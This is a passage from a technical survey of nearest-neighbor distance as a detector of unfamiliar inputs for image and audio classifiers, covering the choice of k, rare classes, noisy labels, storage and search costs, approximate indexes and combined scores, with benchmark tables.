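This method first finds the 5,000 nearest stored embeddings for each held-out familiar image and each artificial one. One search per image is enough to test all ten candidate values of k. For each candidate, the method sets the threshold from the familiar images and counts how many artificial images pass. It then chooses the k that lets the fewest through.

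Sun and colleagues call their detector "OOD-agnostic". It can work without real unfamiliar examples, and the label is accurate for the threshold, but the choice of k depends on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

The artificial images also may not represent unfamiliar inputs well. Zhang and colleagues would count a speckled photograph of a dog as familiar because it still shows a dog. If k is chosen partly to reject such images, the detector may reject inputs that the classifier could handle. Most near test sets contain new kinds of objects, and none of the artificial images shows one.

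When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial outliers made by distorting images with noise, it memorized the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting new kinds of outliers. Choosing k from ten candidates leaves much less room for such overfitting. On ImageNet, the k that Sun and colleagues chose by validation also performed best on the real test collections. This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from one dataset and a coarse list of candidates.

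Zhang and colleagues tune k on real unfamiliar images instead. They set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for the CIFAR benchmarks and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet, and they keep the validation categories out of the test sets. This is stricter than the earlier practice of tuning on the test images. But the test sets include other images from the same two collections, so the chosen k may work better on the benchmark than on the inputs a deployed system will receive.

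*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, tested eleven values of k from 1 to 1,000 and chose 5, 50 and 5 for its three medical datasets and 200 for ImageNet. With the full ImageNet training set as the bank, 200 would be 16% of the images in a class, a fifth of the 2022 choice. A default from another dataset or network can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of five or more.

Developers sometimes know roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect. *Veri-Car* (2024), a system that identifies the make and model of vehicles, allows them to choose the k that lets through the smallest share of unfamiliar samples while accepting 95% of familiar ones. This is sensible if the samples resemble the inputs the system will receive. Without suitable samples, developers can still use the limits from the cat example, because they can count duplicates and small groups in the training data.

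### Rare classes

Using a single k for all classes works worst for rare classes. Suppose most classes have 5,000 stored examples, one has 30, and k is 50. The 50 nearest neighbors of a new member of the rare class must then include at least 20 examples from other classes, so its distance score can be large even if it looks exactly like the stored members of its own class.

The usual threshold does not protect against this. If the rare class makes up 1% of familiar inputs, the detector could reject all of its members and still accept 95% of familiar inputs. Standard benchmarks hardly test for this, because the CIFAR classes are all the same size and most ImageNet classes are similar in size. A developer with uneven data should check the acceptance rate for each class.

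One possible remedy is to search only the predicted class and make k a fixed share of that class's size. At 10%, k would be 500 for the large classes and 3 for the rare one. The distances would then be more comparable across classes, but two or three strays in the rare class could again have a large effect. The detector would also depend on the classifier's prediction, which is likely to be less reliable for rare classes.

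Shrinking the bank can make the problem worse. In a random 1% sample of CIFAR-100, each class has about five images on average, and there is a roughly even chance that at least one of the 100 classes has none. Images from a missing class would have no close neighbors at any k.

Choosing representative images instead of random ones can still leave out some classes. Mannix and Bondell group the training images into clusters and keep the most central image of each. When they selected 202 images from a dataset with 101 kinds of food, only a quarter of the runs included every class. They note that the method can miss classes with few training examples, and suggest choosing a fixed number of images from each class if labels are available.

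### Training sets with wrong labels

Wrong training labels can make neighbor distance worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs. The score doesn't use the labels, but the network learns its features from them. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing a share of the labels. The table gives the average FPR95 of neighbor distance, in percent, over six unfamiliar test sets. The last column is for networks trained with VolMinNet, which estimates how often labelers confuse each pair of classes and corrects the training loss accordingly.

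| Share of wrong labels | Contrastive training | VolMinNet training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.1 | 15.0 |
| 10% | 33.8 | 16.6 |
| 30% | 36.4 | 27.8 |
| 50% | 49.7 | 34.0 |

Every row uses the same stored photographs, so the bank contains no additional strays, but the network places the photographs differently. Al Azad and Ibrahim show that the groups of training embeddings become more distorted and more mixed as the share of wrong labels rises. Changing k probably cannot repair this, because it only changes how the detector measures distances in the distorted space. Better training helps much more. With half the labels wrong, VolMinNet lowered FPR95 by about 16 points, and Al Azad and Ibrahim's proposed method lowered it by 22.

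The FPR95 of neighbor distance was 35.5%, 32.0% and 27.3% with three comparable sets of human labels, so small differences in the table, such as the gap between 33.8% and 36.4%, could easily be chance. The rise from 21.1% to 49.7% is too large to explain by chance.

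## Memory and search cost

A neighbor-distance detector uses its bank of stored embeddings for every prediction, so it can take up far more memory than the network it monitors. Memory and search time both grow in proportion to the number of stored embeddings. The simplest of many ways to reduce both is to store embeddings for only a random 1% of the training set, which barely worsened detection on ImageNet.

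### Storage and arithmetic

With four bytes per number, the sizes are as follows.

| Stored data | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 bank | 50,000 × 512 | 0.10 GB |
| ImageNet bank | 1,281,167 × 2,048 | 10.5 GB |
| Gaussian model for ImageNet | 1,000 means of 2,048, plus a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix | 0.025 GB |

The ResNet-50 that produces the ImageNet embeddings has about 0.1 GB of weights, so the bank is about 100 times as large as the network.

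The distance between two unit-length embeddings follows from their dot product, which takes one multiplication per coordinate. An exact search of the ImageNet bank therefore takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per query. The ResNet-50 uses about 4.1 billion to process an image, so the search adds about 64%. A ViT-B/16 uses about 17.5 billion but produces embeddings of only 768 numbers, so the search adds about 6%.

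For a single query, reading the bank from memory can take longer than doing the multiplications. An Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card reads roughly 940 GB per second from its memory, so one pass over a 10.5 GB bank takes at least 11 ms. Queries that arrive together can share one pass. Faiss, the open-source search software that Sun and colleagues used, turns a large enough batch of queries into a matrix multiplication (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024, *The Faiss library*).

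### Measured running times

Sun and colleagues reported these times per image for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Score | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7.04 |
| Neighbor distance, 1% of the bank | 7.04 |
| Neighbor distance, full bank | 10.31 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 35.83 |

Searching the full bank thus took about 3.3 ms per query. The paper gives neither the hardware nor the batch size, but each pass over the bank probably served several queries. Reading 10.5 GB in 3.3 ms for each query would require a bandwidth of about 3,200 GB per second, and the fastest Nvidia cards in common use at the time managed about 2,000. The search would probably take longer in a system that receives one image at a time.

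The 35.83 ms for Mahalanobis distance is probably due more to the code than to the method. An efficient program multiplies the embedding by one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and compares the result with 1,000 transformed class means. That takes about 6 million multiplications, roughly 1/420 as many as the neighbor search. Evaluating the full formula separately for each class would take about 4.2 billion, which might explain the slow result.

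Later measurements of search time also vary. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports 15.6 ms per ImageNet query on an RTX 3090, while *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports 8.3 ms on the same type of card. Both report about 20 GiB of storage, twice the size calculated above. Eight-byte numbers or a second copy of the bank would explain the difference. *CORE* reports an index of about 10 GB, consistent with the calculation.

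*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* provides timings from 2026, on an RTX 5080, for its whole procedure, which scores many transformed versions of each input. The table shows how much longer the procedure took with nearest-neighbor distances than with the energy score.

| Data | Total time with energy score (ms) | Extra time, neighbor distance | Extra time, Mahalanobis distance |
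|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.89 | 26% | 5% |
| EMNIST characters | 0.90 | 21% | 40% |
| Sketches | 5.82 | 6% | 3% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 35.84 | 4% | 5% |

Neighbor search increases running time by the largest percentage when the rest of the procedure is fast. For the digits, the search added 63% to the arithmetic operations in a forward pass, but the procedure took only 26% longer, so operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. The bank also increased the detector's size from 19 to 230 MB, even with each number stored in two bytes. The Mahalanobis code combined several layers, so its running times do not apply to the single-layer score.

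### Keeping a random sample

A random 1% of the ImageNet bank has about 12,800 embeddings and takes up 105 MB. With k scaled down to match, average FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18% on the contrastive network and fell slightly on the ordinary network, from 54.68% to 54.32%. Across the four test collections, the largest change was on textures with the contrastive network, where FPR95 rose from 15.55% to 16.97%.

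A random sample preserves the relative density of different regions, so it preserves the ranking of most inputs. Because ImageNet's classes are large and similar in size, these results do not show how often a sample would miss the small groups discussed in the previous section. On balanced data, a random sample is a sensible first choice, and a more elaborate method is worth using only if it performs better.

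### Choosing representatives

A coreset is a small subset chosen to represent the whole set. PatchCore, a detector of manufacturing defects from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), needs one because it stores many feature vectors per training image, taken from small patches of the image. Its smallest version keeps 1% of these vectors. PatchCore selects them greedily, starting with one vector and repeatedly adding the one farthest from everything chosen so far.

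This procedure aims to leave no stored vector far from a chosen one. Suppose every original vector is within a distance $\rho$ of some chosen vector. The triangle inequality then gives

$$r_1^{\text{full}}(z) \le r_1^{\text{coreset}}(z) \le r_1^{\text{full}}(z) + \rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.05, for example, the nearest-neighbor distance can rise by at most 0.05. Random sampling has no such limit. But the limit applies only to k = 1, because several of an input's original neighbors may share one representative.

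Greedy selection also keeps strays. In the earlier bank of cat photographs, a selection starting from the ordinary cat at 0 degrees adds the hairless cat at 124 degrees, then the mislabeled aeroplane at 60 degrees. The resulting three-vector bank covers both kinds of cat but includes the stray. A random sample of three of the ten vectors would include it only 30% of the time. Strays should therefore be removed before selection, if possible.

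Building a coreset can take a lot of time and memory, even though searching it takes little. According to *LUMIN* (2026), PatchCore's selection requires the distances between all pairs of patches. Storing these distances for the ImageNet bank would take 6.6 TB, but a program can avoid this by keeping only each vector's distance to the closest chosen one and updating it as more are chosen. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) points out that the standard method also collects all the features before it discards any, so it saves no memory during construction. That paper proposes a version with a fixed memory limit. Random sampling needs only one pass through the features and no distance calculations.

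Mannix and Bondell used k-means to choose their representative images, called exemplars. They kept 40 for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 600 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the search time from 0.15 ms to 0.0002 ms per image. The table gives AUROC on the near test sets, in percent, with the full bank and then with exemplars only. All three networks build on DINOv2. PALM adds layers and trains them to group each class around several prototypes. Mannix and Bondell's own method, MoLAR, trains the added layers to group images around the exemplars.

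| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unmodified | 95.8 → 93.9 | 89.9 → 88.3 | 86.3 → 87.1 |
| PALM | 94.3 → 91.7 | 86.4 → 85.2 | 89.1 → 88.2 |
| MoLAR | 95.4 → 94.4 | 94.9 → 95.5 | 90.7 → 91.4 |

Shrinking the banks by a factor of more than 100 causes small losses and sometimes a gain. MoLAR does best with exemplars, as expected from its training. It already computes the distances to the exemplars when it classifies an image, so detection adds no search.

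On CIFAR-10, MoLAR's AUROC on the near sets was 94.4% with exemplars chosen by k-means and 89.6% with random ones. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only 1.2 points. These figures include the effect of training with better exemplars, so they overstate how much better selection would help a network that is already trained.

### Using fewer bytes per embedding

Compression keeps every training example but records its position less precisely. Douze and colleagues describe several formats. Applied to the ImageNet bank, they give these sizes:

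| Format | Bytes per embedding | Size of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Four-byte numbers | 8,192 | 10.5 GB |
| Two-byte numbers | 4,096 | 5.2 GB |
| One-byte numbers | 2,048 | 2.6 GB |
| One bit per number | 256 | 0.33 GB |
| Product quantization, 64 pieces | 64 | 0.08 GB |

Rounding each coordinate to one byte changes distances very little. If the coordinates of a normalized embedding lie between 0 and 0.2, the 256 available values are about 0.0008 apart. The rounding errors in all 2,048 coordinates together move the embedding by only about 0.01, and no distance can change by more than that. Storing one bit per coordinate is much cruder, since the bit records only whether the coordinate exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero would be useless for a ResNet-50, whose embeddings have no negative coordinates.

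Product quantization saves the most memory in this table. In the 64-piece version, it works as follows:

1. Cut each embedding into 64 pieces of 32 numbers.
2. For each position, group the training pieces into 256 clusters with k-means.
3. Replace each piece with the number of its cluster, which fits in one byte.
4. For a new query, compute the squared distance from each of its pieces to the 256 cluster centers for that position.
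5. For each stored embedding, look up the 64 relevant squared distances and add them.

The query stays at full precision. Comparing it with each stored embedding takes 64 lookups instead of 2,048 multiplications, so the search uses less arithmetic as well as less memory.

Compressing the bank by replacing each group of stored points with its center tends to make distances slightly too short, because it removes the spread within each group. Suppose two stored points lie at 0 and 2 on a line, with their center at 1, and a query lies at 4. The true squared distances are 16 and 4, which average 10, but the squared distance to the center is 9. This error can change how inputs rank only if it is uneven, for instance because the clusters fit some classes better than others. Either way, the threshold should come from distances to the compressed bank.

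The compressed full bank is about as large as the uncompressed 1% sample. It keeps rare groups that the sample might lose, but its distances are less exact. Product quantization is therefore best suited to large, uneven training sets.

### Searching part of the bank

An index organizes the bank so that a search can skip most of it. An inverted file, for example, divides the bank into $K$ clusters and searches only the $P$ clusters whose centers are closest to the query. With clusters of equal size and $n$ stored embeddings, Douze and colleagues give the number of distances to compute as

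$$K + \frac{P\,n}{K}$$

which is smallest when $K = \sqrt{Pn}$. For ImageNet with $P = 10$, this means about 3,600 clusters and 7,200 distances per query, some 180 times fewer than an exact search. But ten clusters hold only about 3,600 embeddings. That is probably plenty for k = 10, but it is a tight limit for k = 1,000, because many of the 1,000 nearest embeddings may lie in other clusters. A large k therefore makes it harder to save time this way.

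A graph index links each stored embedding to some of its neighbors and to a few more distant embeddings. The search follows links toward the query and keeps a list of the most promising embeddings to visit next. Douze and colleagues recommend graphs for banks of up to about a million vectors when memory is not a constraint. Storing 64 links per embedding, at four bytes each, adds only 3% to the size of an uncompressed ImageNet embedding.

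Locality-sensitive hashing assigns vectors to buckets so that similar ones are likely to share a bucket, then searches only the query's bucket or a few nearby ones. Papernot and McDaniel used it because their method searches every layer of the network, and the early layers produce tens of thousands of numbers per input. Douze and colleagues consider the basic form of this hashing a poor choice above about ten dimensions because its buckets do not adapt to the data, but Papernot and McDaniel used a version that adapts.

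An index does not always make search faster. For the MNIST experiments in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization*, Faiss was no faster than comparing each query with the whole bank. Sun and colleagues mention the speed of approximate search as an advantage of their method, but they ran their experiments with an exact Faiss index. Their results therefore do not show how well the detector works when the search misses neighbors.

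### When the search misses a neighbor

If the search computes distances exactly but misses some neighbors, the k-th distance it returns is either correct or too large. Missed neighbors can therefore make a familiar input look unfamiliar and cause a false alarm, but at a given threshold they never cause an unfamiliar input to go unflagged. Compression can cause both kinds of error because it can lengthen or shorten distances.

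The usual measure of accuracy is recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbors that the search returns. With k = 50 and a recall of 90%, the last embedding returned is roughly the true 56th neighbor if the misses are random. An earlier section estimated the intrinsic dimension at 15, which would put that neighbor less than 1% farther away than the 50th. With k = 1, missing the nearest neighbor typically raises the distance by about 5%. Errors of this size should hardly affect detection.

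A search that ends in the wrong region does more harm. *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) found that graph searches usually reach the query's surroundings but often return only some of the true neighbors, because useful links are missing. From certain starting points, they may not reach the surroundings. In the cat example, if a search for the hairless cat at 121 degrees never left the ordinary cats, it would return a distance of 1.65 instead of 0.02. Small, isolated groups seem most at risk, so overall recall can be excellent even when searches for one rare class fail.

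Search is also less reliable for unusual queries. *OOD-DiskANN* (2022) describes a large drop in accuracy and speed when queries come from a different distribution than the stored vectors. In the tests of *ParlayANN* (2023), graph indexes still reached a recall of at least 80% on such queries, but ran 12 to 20 times slower than on other datasets at the same recall. Non-graph indexes lost much more accuracy. *VIBE* (2025) also measured slower searches for out-of-distribution queries at a fixed average recall of 95%.

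The queries in these studies are mostly text searches of stored images, not unfamiliar photographs. If the pattern carries over to photographs, it is fairly harmless for detection, because most misses would affect inputs that the detector should flag anyway. The slowdown could matter more in a system with a strict time limit.

Tuning an index on sample queries does not guarantee good recall on every new query. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) tuned large graph indexes for 99% recall on queries from another distribution. In five of eight settings, more of the new queries fell short than the target allowed. A detector's threshold should therefore be set using held-out familiar inputs, searched with the same index and settings as in deployment. The overall false-alarm rate then stays near 5% despite the misses, although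 the false alarms may still concentrate in a rare class.

### Replacing the search with a projection

Kernel methods can avoid the search altogether. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) proposed this approach, and Fang and colleagues extended it in their longer paper of the same main title. They measure the similarity of two normalized embeddings with a Gaussian kernel:

$$\kappa(z,z') = e^{-\gamma\lVert z-z'\rVert^2} \approx \Phi(z)^\top\Phi(z')$$

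With $\gamma = 5$, for example, the similarity is 0.91 at a distance of 0.14 and 0.09 at a distance of 0.70. The map $\Phi$ turns each embedding into a new vector whose dot products approximate these similarities. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions $U$ of the mapped training data around their mean $\mu$, and the score is the part of a new input that these directions cannot reproduce:

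$$e(z) = \bigl\lVert (I-UU^\top)(\Phi(z)-\mu) \bigr\rVert_2$$

A large error indicates an unfamiliar input. Fang and colleagues build $\Phi$ in two ways. Random Fourier features take the cosines of 4,096 random projections of the embedding. The Nyström method compares the embedding with 2,048 training examples, called landmarks. With either method, the memory and computation needed to score an input no longer depend on the size of the training set.

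| | Neighbor distance | Random features | Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per query (ms) | 15.59 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Storage | 20 GiB | 93 MiB | 83 MiB |
| FPR95, ordinary ResNet-50 (%) | 53.97 | 48.60 | 38.15 |
| FPR95, contrastive ResNet-50 (%) | 38.47 | 32.11 | 20.09 |
| FPR95, ViT-B/16 (%) | 56.75 | 51.25 | 41.92 |

Both versions were faster than the full neighbor search and had a lower average FPR95. They compute a different score, so faster search does not explain the lower FPR95. Much of the Nyström version's improvement comes from its choice of landmarks, the training images with the lowest energy scores, on which the classifier is least confident. With random landmarks, FPR95 on the ordinary ResNet-50 was 49.94%. With the highest-scoring images, it was 58.23%, which is worse than neighbor distance.

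The method also has more settings to tune, including $\gamma$ and the number of directions in $U$, and the Nyström version is especially sensitive to $\gamma$. It does not always outperform neighbor distance, whose FPR95 on textures with the contrastive network was 15.55%, compared with 24.49% for this method. A fair test of the computational savings would also include neighbor search with a 1% bank, which already takes almost no computation.

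### Keeping the bank up to date

If a new camera produces slightly different photographs of the same classes, an operator can embed some of them and add them to the bank without retraining the network. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction* argues that detectors that rely on training features must be retrained when the training set expands, but neighbor distance only requires adding vectors and setting the threshold again.

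Extending the bank changes the detector but not the classifier. If someone adds aeroplanes to the bank of a cat-and-dog classifier, the detector will accept aeroplanes, but the classifier will still label them as cats or dogs. New examples should therefore belong to classes that the classifier can already recognize.

Changing the network requires rebuilding the bank, because embeddings from different networks are not comparable. Even brief fine-tuning can change the embeddings. At 7.04 ms per image, embedding the ImageNet training set again would take about two and a half hours. This takes little time compared with training, but it requires the original images, so an operator who has kept only the embeddings cannot rebuild the bank.

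The bank also holds a separate record of each training example in it. Anyone who has a photograph and can see the k = 1 distance can check whether the photograph is in the bank, since an identical image will have a distance of almost zero. A larger k hides this unless the bank contains duplicates. A Gaussian model stores only averages, so no single entry corresponds to one photograph.

Some indexes make it harder to delete an example, for instance when someone withdraws permission to use a photograph. In a plain list, the operator removes one row. An inverted file may need a full scan to find the entry unless it keeps a separate directory. Douze and colleagues note that HNSW, the most popular graph index for medium-sized banks, does not support deletion in Faiss, so the operator would have to rebuild the graph or use other software.

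Removing an example's row from the bank may not remove every trace of it. Cluster centers computed from the old bank still reflect the example slightly, and so do the network's weights if it was in the training set. If the example was a coreset member or an exemplar, the operator has to choose a replacement, or the bank may no longer cover that kind of input.

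## Which unfamiliar inputs the distance catches and which it misses

Neighbor distance is good at flagging inputs that look nothing like the training data. It is much less reliable for new kinds of objects that resemble familiar ones, especially when the classifier has many classes. Combining it with other signals can help, but no method can use information that the embedding does not contain.

### Results on the standard benchmark

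Zhang and colleagues compared neighbor distance with other post-hoc detectors on ordinary classifiers, using the near and far test sets described in the first section. The table gives AUROC in percent for neighbor distance and maximum softmax probability (MSP). ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k.

| Training data | Near, neighbors | Near, MSP | Far, neighbors | Far, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
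| CIFAR-10 | 90.64 | 88.03 | 92.96 | 90.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.18 | 80.27 | 82.40 | 77.76 |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.57 | 83.34 | 93.16 | 90.13 |
| ImageNet-1k | 71.10 | 76.02 | 90.18 | 85.23 |

On the far sets, neighbor distance did better than softmax confidence for all four kinds of training data. On the near sets, it scored highest of any post-hoc detector for CIFAR-10 but about five points below softmax confidence for ImageNet-1k, probably because ImageNet-1k has many similar classes. A photograph of a new dog breed will have close neighbors among the hundred or so breeds in the bank, while the classifier may split its probability among several of them.

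Wrong labels may also explain part of the gap. Many images in SSB-hard, one of the two near ImageNet sets, show a training class but are labeled unfamiliar, so their low neighbor distances may be correct. The wrong labels may also favor softmax confidence, because Li and colleagues found that classifiers are less certain about images to which several labels apply. Nobody has measured how much of the five-point gap the wrong labels explain.

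The ImageNet-1k figures come from a single ResNet-50. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained. The type of test set explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and near sets were the hardest. The pairing of detector and network explained another 21%, far more than either one alone. No detector was best for every network. For networks trained with strong augmentation or regularization, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, including neighbor distance, because these detectors' results vary less with the training recipe.

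### Near and far sounds

The same difference between near and far inputs appears in audio. In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) trained a small network to recognize 31 spoken English keywords and tested it on other recordings. ODIN is the refinement of the softmax baseline mentioned in the first section. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

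| Unfamiliar recordings | Neighbor distance | ODIN | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in several languages (Voxforge) | 2.73 | 2.40 | 31.24 |
| Coughs, sneezes and other vocal sounds | 4.65 | 2.87 | 36.23 |
| Spanish keywords | 39.37 | 56.21 | 67.33 |
| Spoken commands (SpeechCommands) | 52.29 | 63.44 | 73.01 |

All three detectors did poorly on the last two collections, which consist of short spoken words like the training data. But neighbor distance did best of the three there, unlike on ImageNet, so inputs similar to the training data are not always a particular weakness of this score. The paper does not mention removing words shared by the English collections, and any such word would be familiar.

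In a second experiment, Bukhsh and Saeed trained the same kind of network on six types of vocal sound. Neighbor distance had an average FPR95 of 43.9% over seven unfamiliar collections, compared with 61.8% for the best other method. With a different network design, its FPR95 fell to 16.7% and ODIN's to 16.8%, so neighbor distance had almost no advantage over ODIN.

### A fox between cats and dogs

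Park and colleagues use the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs to explain why the distance works poorly on near inputs. A fox belongs to neither class, but its embedding may lie in the narrow gap between them. The fox's neighbor distance can then be no larger than that of an unusual cat on the outer edge of the cat class.

Softmax confidence has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is low in the gap between the two classes, where both match about equally well, but it can be very high far outside both if one matches much better than the other.

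Their detector, Nearest Neighbor Guidance, multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{base}}(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}\cos\bigl(z_{(i)}, z\bigr)$$

Here $S_{\text{base}}(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the input, $z$ is the input's embedding, and $s_i$ is the same confidence score for the stored example with embedding $z_i$. The k neighbors are the stored examples with the largest products $s_i\cos(z_i,z)$, rather than the k closest. Stored examples with low confidence scores therefore have less influence, which should limit the harm from outliers among them. An input at right angles to every stored embedding gets a score of zero, however high $S_{\text{base}}(x)$ is.

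Suppose the bank holds cats at 0, 10 and 20 degrees on a circle and dogs at 50, 60 and 70 degrees. The cat and dog logits are ten times the cosine similarity with the directions at 10 and 60 degrees. With k = 1 and maximum softmax probability as the confidence, three new inputs get these scores:

| New input | Nearest-neighbor distance | Softmax confidence | Guidance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
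| Unusual cat at −15° | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fox at 35° | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Aeroplane at −80° | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The product separates both the fox and the aeroplane from the cat, whereas distance alone fails on the fox and confidence alone fails on the aeroplane. The product would also flag a blurry cat or dog at 35 degrees, because that image has the same embedding as the fox and so gets the same score.

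The method's default confidence measure, the energy score, would not work in this example. It adds up the evidence for both classes, so the fox scores as slightly more familiar than the unusual cat (9.8 compared with 9.1). It can flag a fox only if embeddings in the gap also produce lower logits, for instance because those embeddings are shorter.

### What the combination achieves

Park and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with k = 10 and a random 1% of the training set as the bank. The figures are FPR95 in percent, averaged over test sets of plants, scenes (two sets), textures and varied photographs (OpenImage-O).

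| Network | Neighbor distance | Energy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.73 | 40.01 | 27.81 |
| MobileNet | 74.24 | 88.70 | 65.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.45 | 38.44 | 34.20 |
| RegNet | 31.26 | 24.73 | 16.53 |

The combination did better than either of its parts on every network, so the two scores must often fail on different images. But on the ResNet-50, two other detectors came within about two points of it. On MobileNet, where energy alone was close to random guessing, the Gaussian score did slightly better, with an FPR95 of 64.87%.

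Three of the five test collections are among the far sets of Zhang and colleagues, and none is a near set, so these results don't show that the method detects foxes. The larger comparison by Krumpl and colleagues included both near ImageNet sets, and Nearest Neighbor Guidance ranked among the best of the 21 detectors overall. But that ranking averages over eight test sets, including handwritten digits and synthetic images, so it is only indirect evidence about near inputs.

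Li and colleagues are generally skeptical of combining features and logits. They added a normalized Gaussian score to maximum softmax probability, which helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on plants or on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes. ViM, another combined detector, was also inconsistent. Li and colleagues did not test Nearest Neighbor Guidance, but one of their arguments applies to it. The logits are computed from the embedding, so if the fox's embedding lies in the middle of the cats, both factors that Nearest Neighbor Guidance multiplies will be high.

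### Storing suspected unfamiliar inputs

A detector in use also receives unfamiliar inputs, and these can help it recognize similar ones later. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, keep a second bank for this purpose:

1. Compute the new input's cosine similarity to its K-th most similar vector in the bank of training examples. Call this $S_{\text{in}}$.
2. Compute its similarity to the fifth most similar vector in the bank of suspected unfamiliar inputs, and subtract this from $S_{\text{in}}$ to get the final score.
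3. If the second bank is full, add the new input only if its $S_{\text{in}}$ is lower than the highest one stored there, and remove the vector with that highest value.

The second bank keeps the least familiar inputs seen so far. It starts with artificial examples made from crops of training images on which the classifier has low confidence.

For example, suppose a house number and an odd photograph of a cat both have an $S_{\text{in}}$ of 0.6, so the first bank alone would not separate them. If the second bank already holds many house numbers, the new one may have a similarity of 0.9 to the fifth most similar of them, which gives a final score of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The cat may have a similarity of only 0.2 to anything there, which gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

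The table compares AUROC, in percent, for standard neighbor distance and for OODD.

| Training data | Near, neighbors | Near, OODD | Far, neighbors | Far, OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.64 | 90.96 | 92.96 | 95.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.18 | 82.10 | 82.40 | 93.64 |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.57 | 85.74 | 93.16 | 95.47 |
| ImageNet-1k | 71.10 | 72.66 | 90.18 | 93.84 |

The gains are larger on the far sets, except for ImageNet-200. This makes sense because an input enters the second bank only if it already looks unfamiliar. A fox that looks like a cat will rarely get in, so the bank does little to help flag later foxes. FPR95 even rose slightly on the near sets for CIFAR-10 (from 34.0% to 36.0%) and ImageNet-1k (from 70.9% to 71.4%).

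Training on unfamiliar examples requires someone to choose them in advance, which this approach avoids. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and a third, "unfamiliar" class, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. It later recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. OODD collects its examples from the inputs it receives and can adapt when those change. In a test on a CIFAR-100 network, the unfamiliar inputs changed from textures to scenes and then to house numbers, and average FPR95 fell from 55.3% to 35.9%.

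The benchmark probably overstates how well this method works, because its test streams contain many unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues found that an oversized second bank fills up with familiar inputs and detection gets worse. The same could happen with a bank of normal size if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Their ImageNet bank has room for 2,048 recent inputs. If only 100 of the first 10,100 inputs are unfamiliar, at least 1,948 places must hold familiar inputs or leftover artificial examples. Members of a rare familiar class could be wrongly flagged most often, since early members may enter the second bank by mistake and cause later ones to be flagged too.

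Yang and colleagues tested a mixture of 10,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images. AUROC fluctuated at first, especially when the second bank started empty, but settled within a few batches. An operator would still have to check the threshold regularly, because an input's score depends on which inputs arrived before it.

### Features that the network has discarded

A more basic problem arises when the network doesn't represent what is new about an input. If a fox and a cat have the same embedding, every score computed from that embedding is the same for both, regardless of the bank, k or the distance measure. If fox embeddings have the same distribution as cat embeddings, no such score can separate the two groups better than chance.

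Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and their embeddings overlapped almost entirely. A Gaussian score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Neighbor distance would have been computed from the same overlapping embeddings.

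One way to estimate how much information embeddings lack in general is to train a linear classifier on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then test it on new images from the same two groups. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar group in advance. The amount by which this classifier's AUROC falls short of 100% is called irreducible error. Even for the largest version of DINOv2, it was over 5% when the unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD.

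"Irreducible" is too strong a word for this figure, because the linear test doesn't set a strict limit for neighbor distance. Suppose familiar embeddings lie near −1 and +1 on a line and unfamiliar ones near 0. A linear classifier can only rank inputs from left to right, so its AUROC is about 50%, while neighbor distance separates the groups perfectly. The linear test is probably still a reasonable guide in practice, since it always did better than the best of the six detectors that Li and colleagues compared with it, although those six did not include neighbor distance.

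They also found that failing to use information the embeddings do contain hurts detection substantially. When they used unfamiliar images to choose which principal directions to keep, the Gaussian score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worked poorly for textures and plants, so choosing them requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Neighbor distance weights all directions equally instead of selecting some.

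### Replies to the objection

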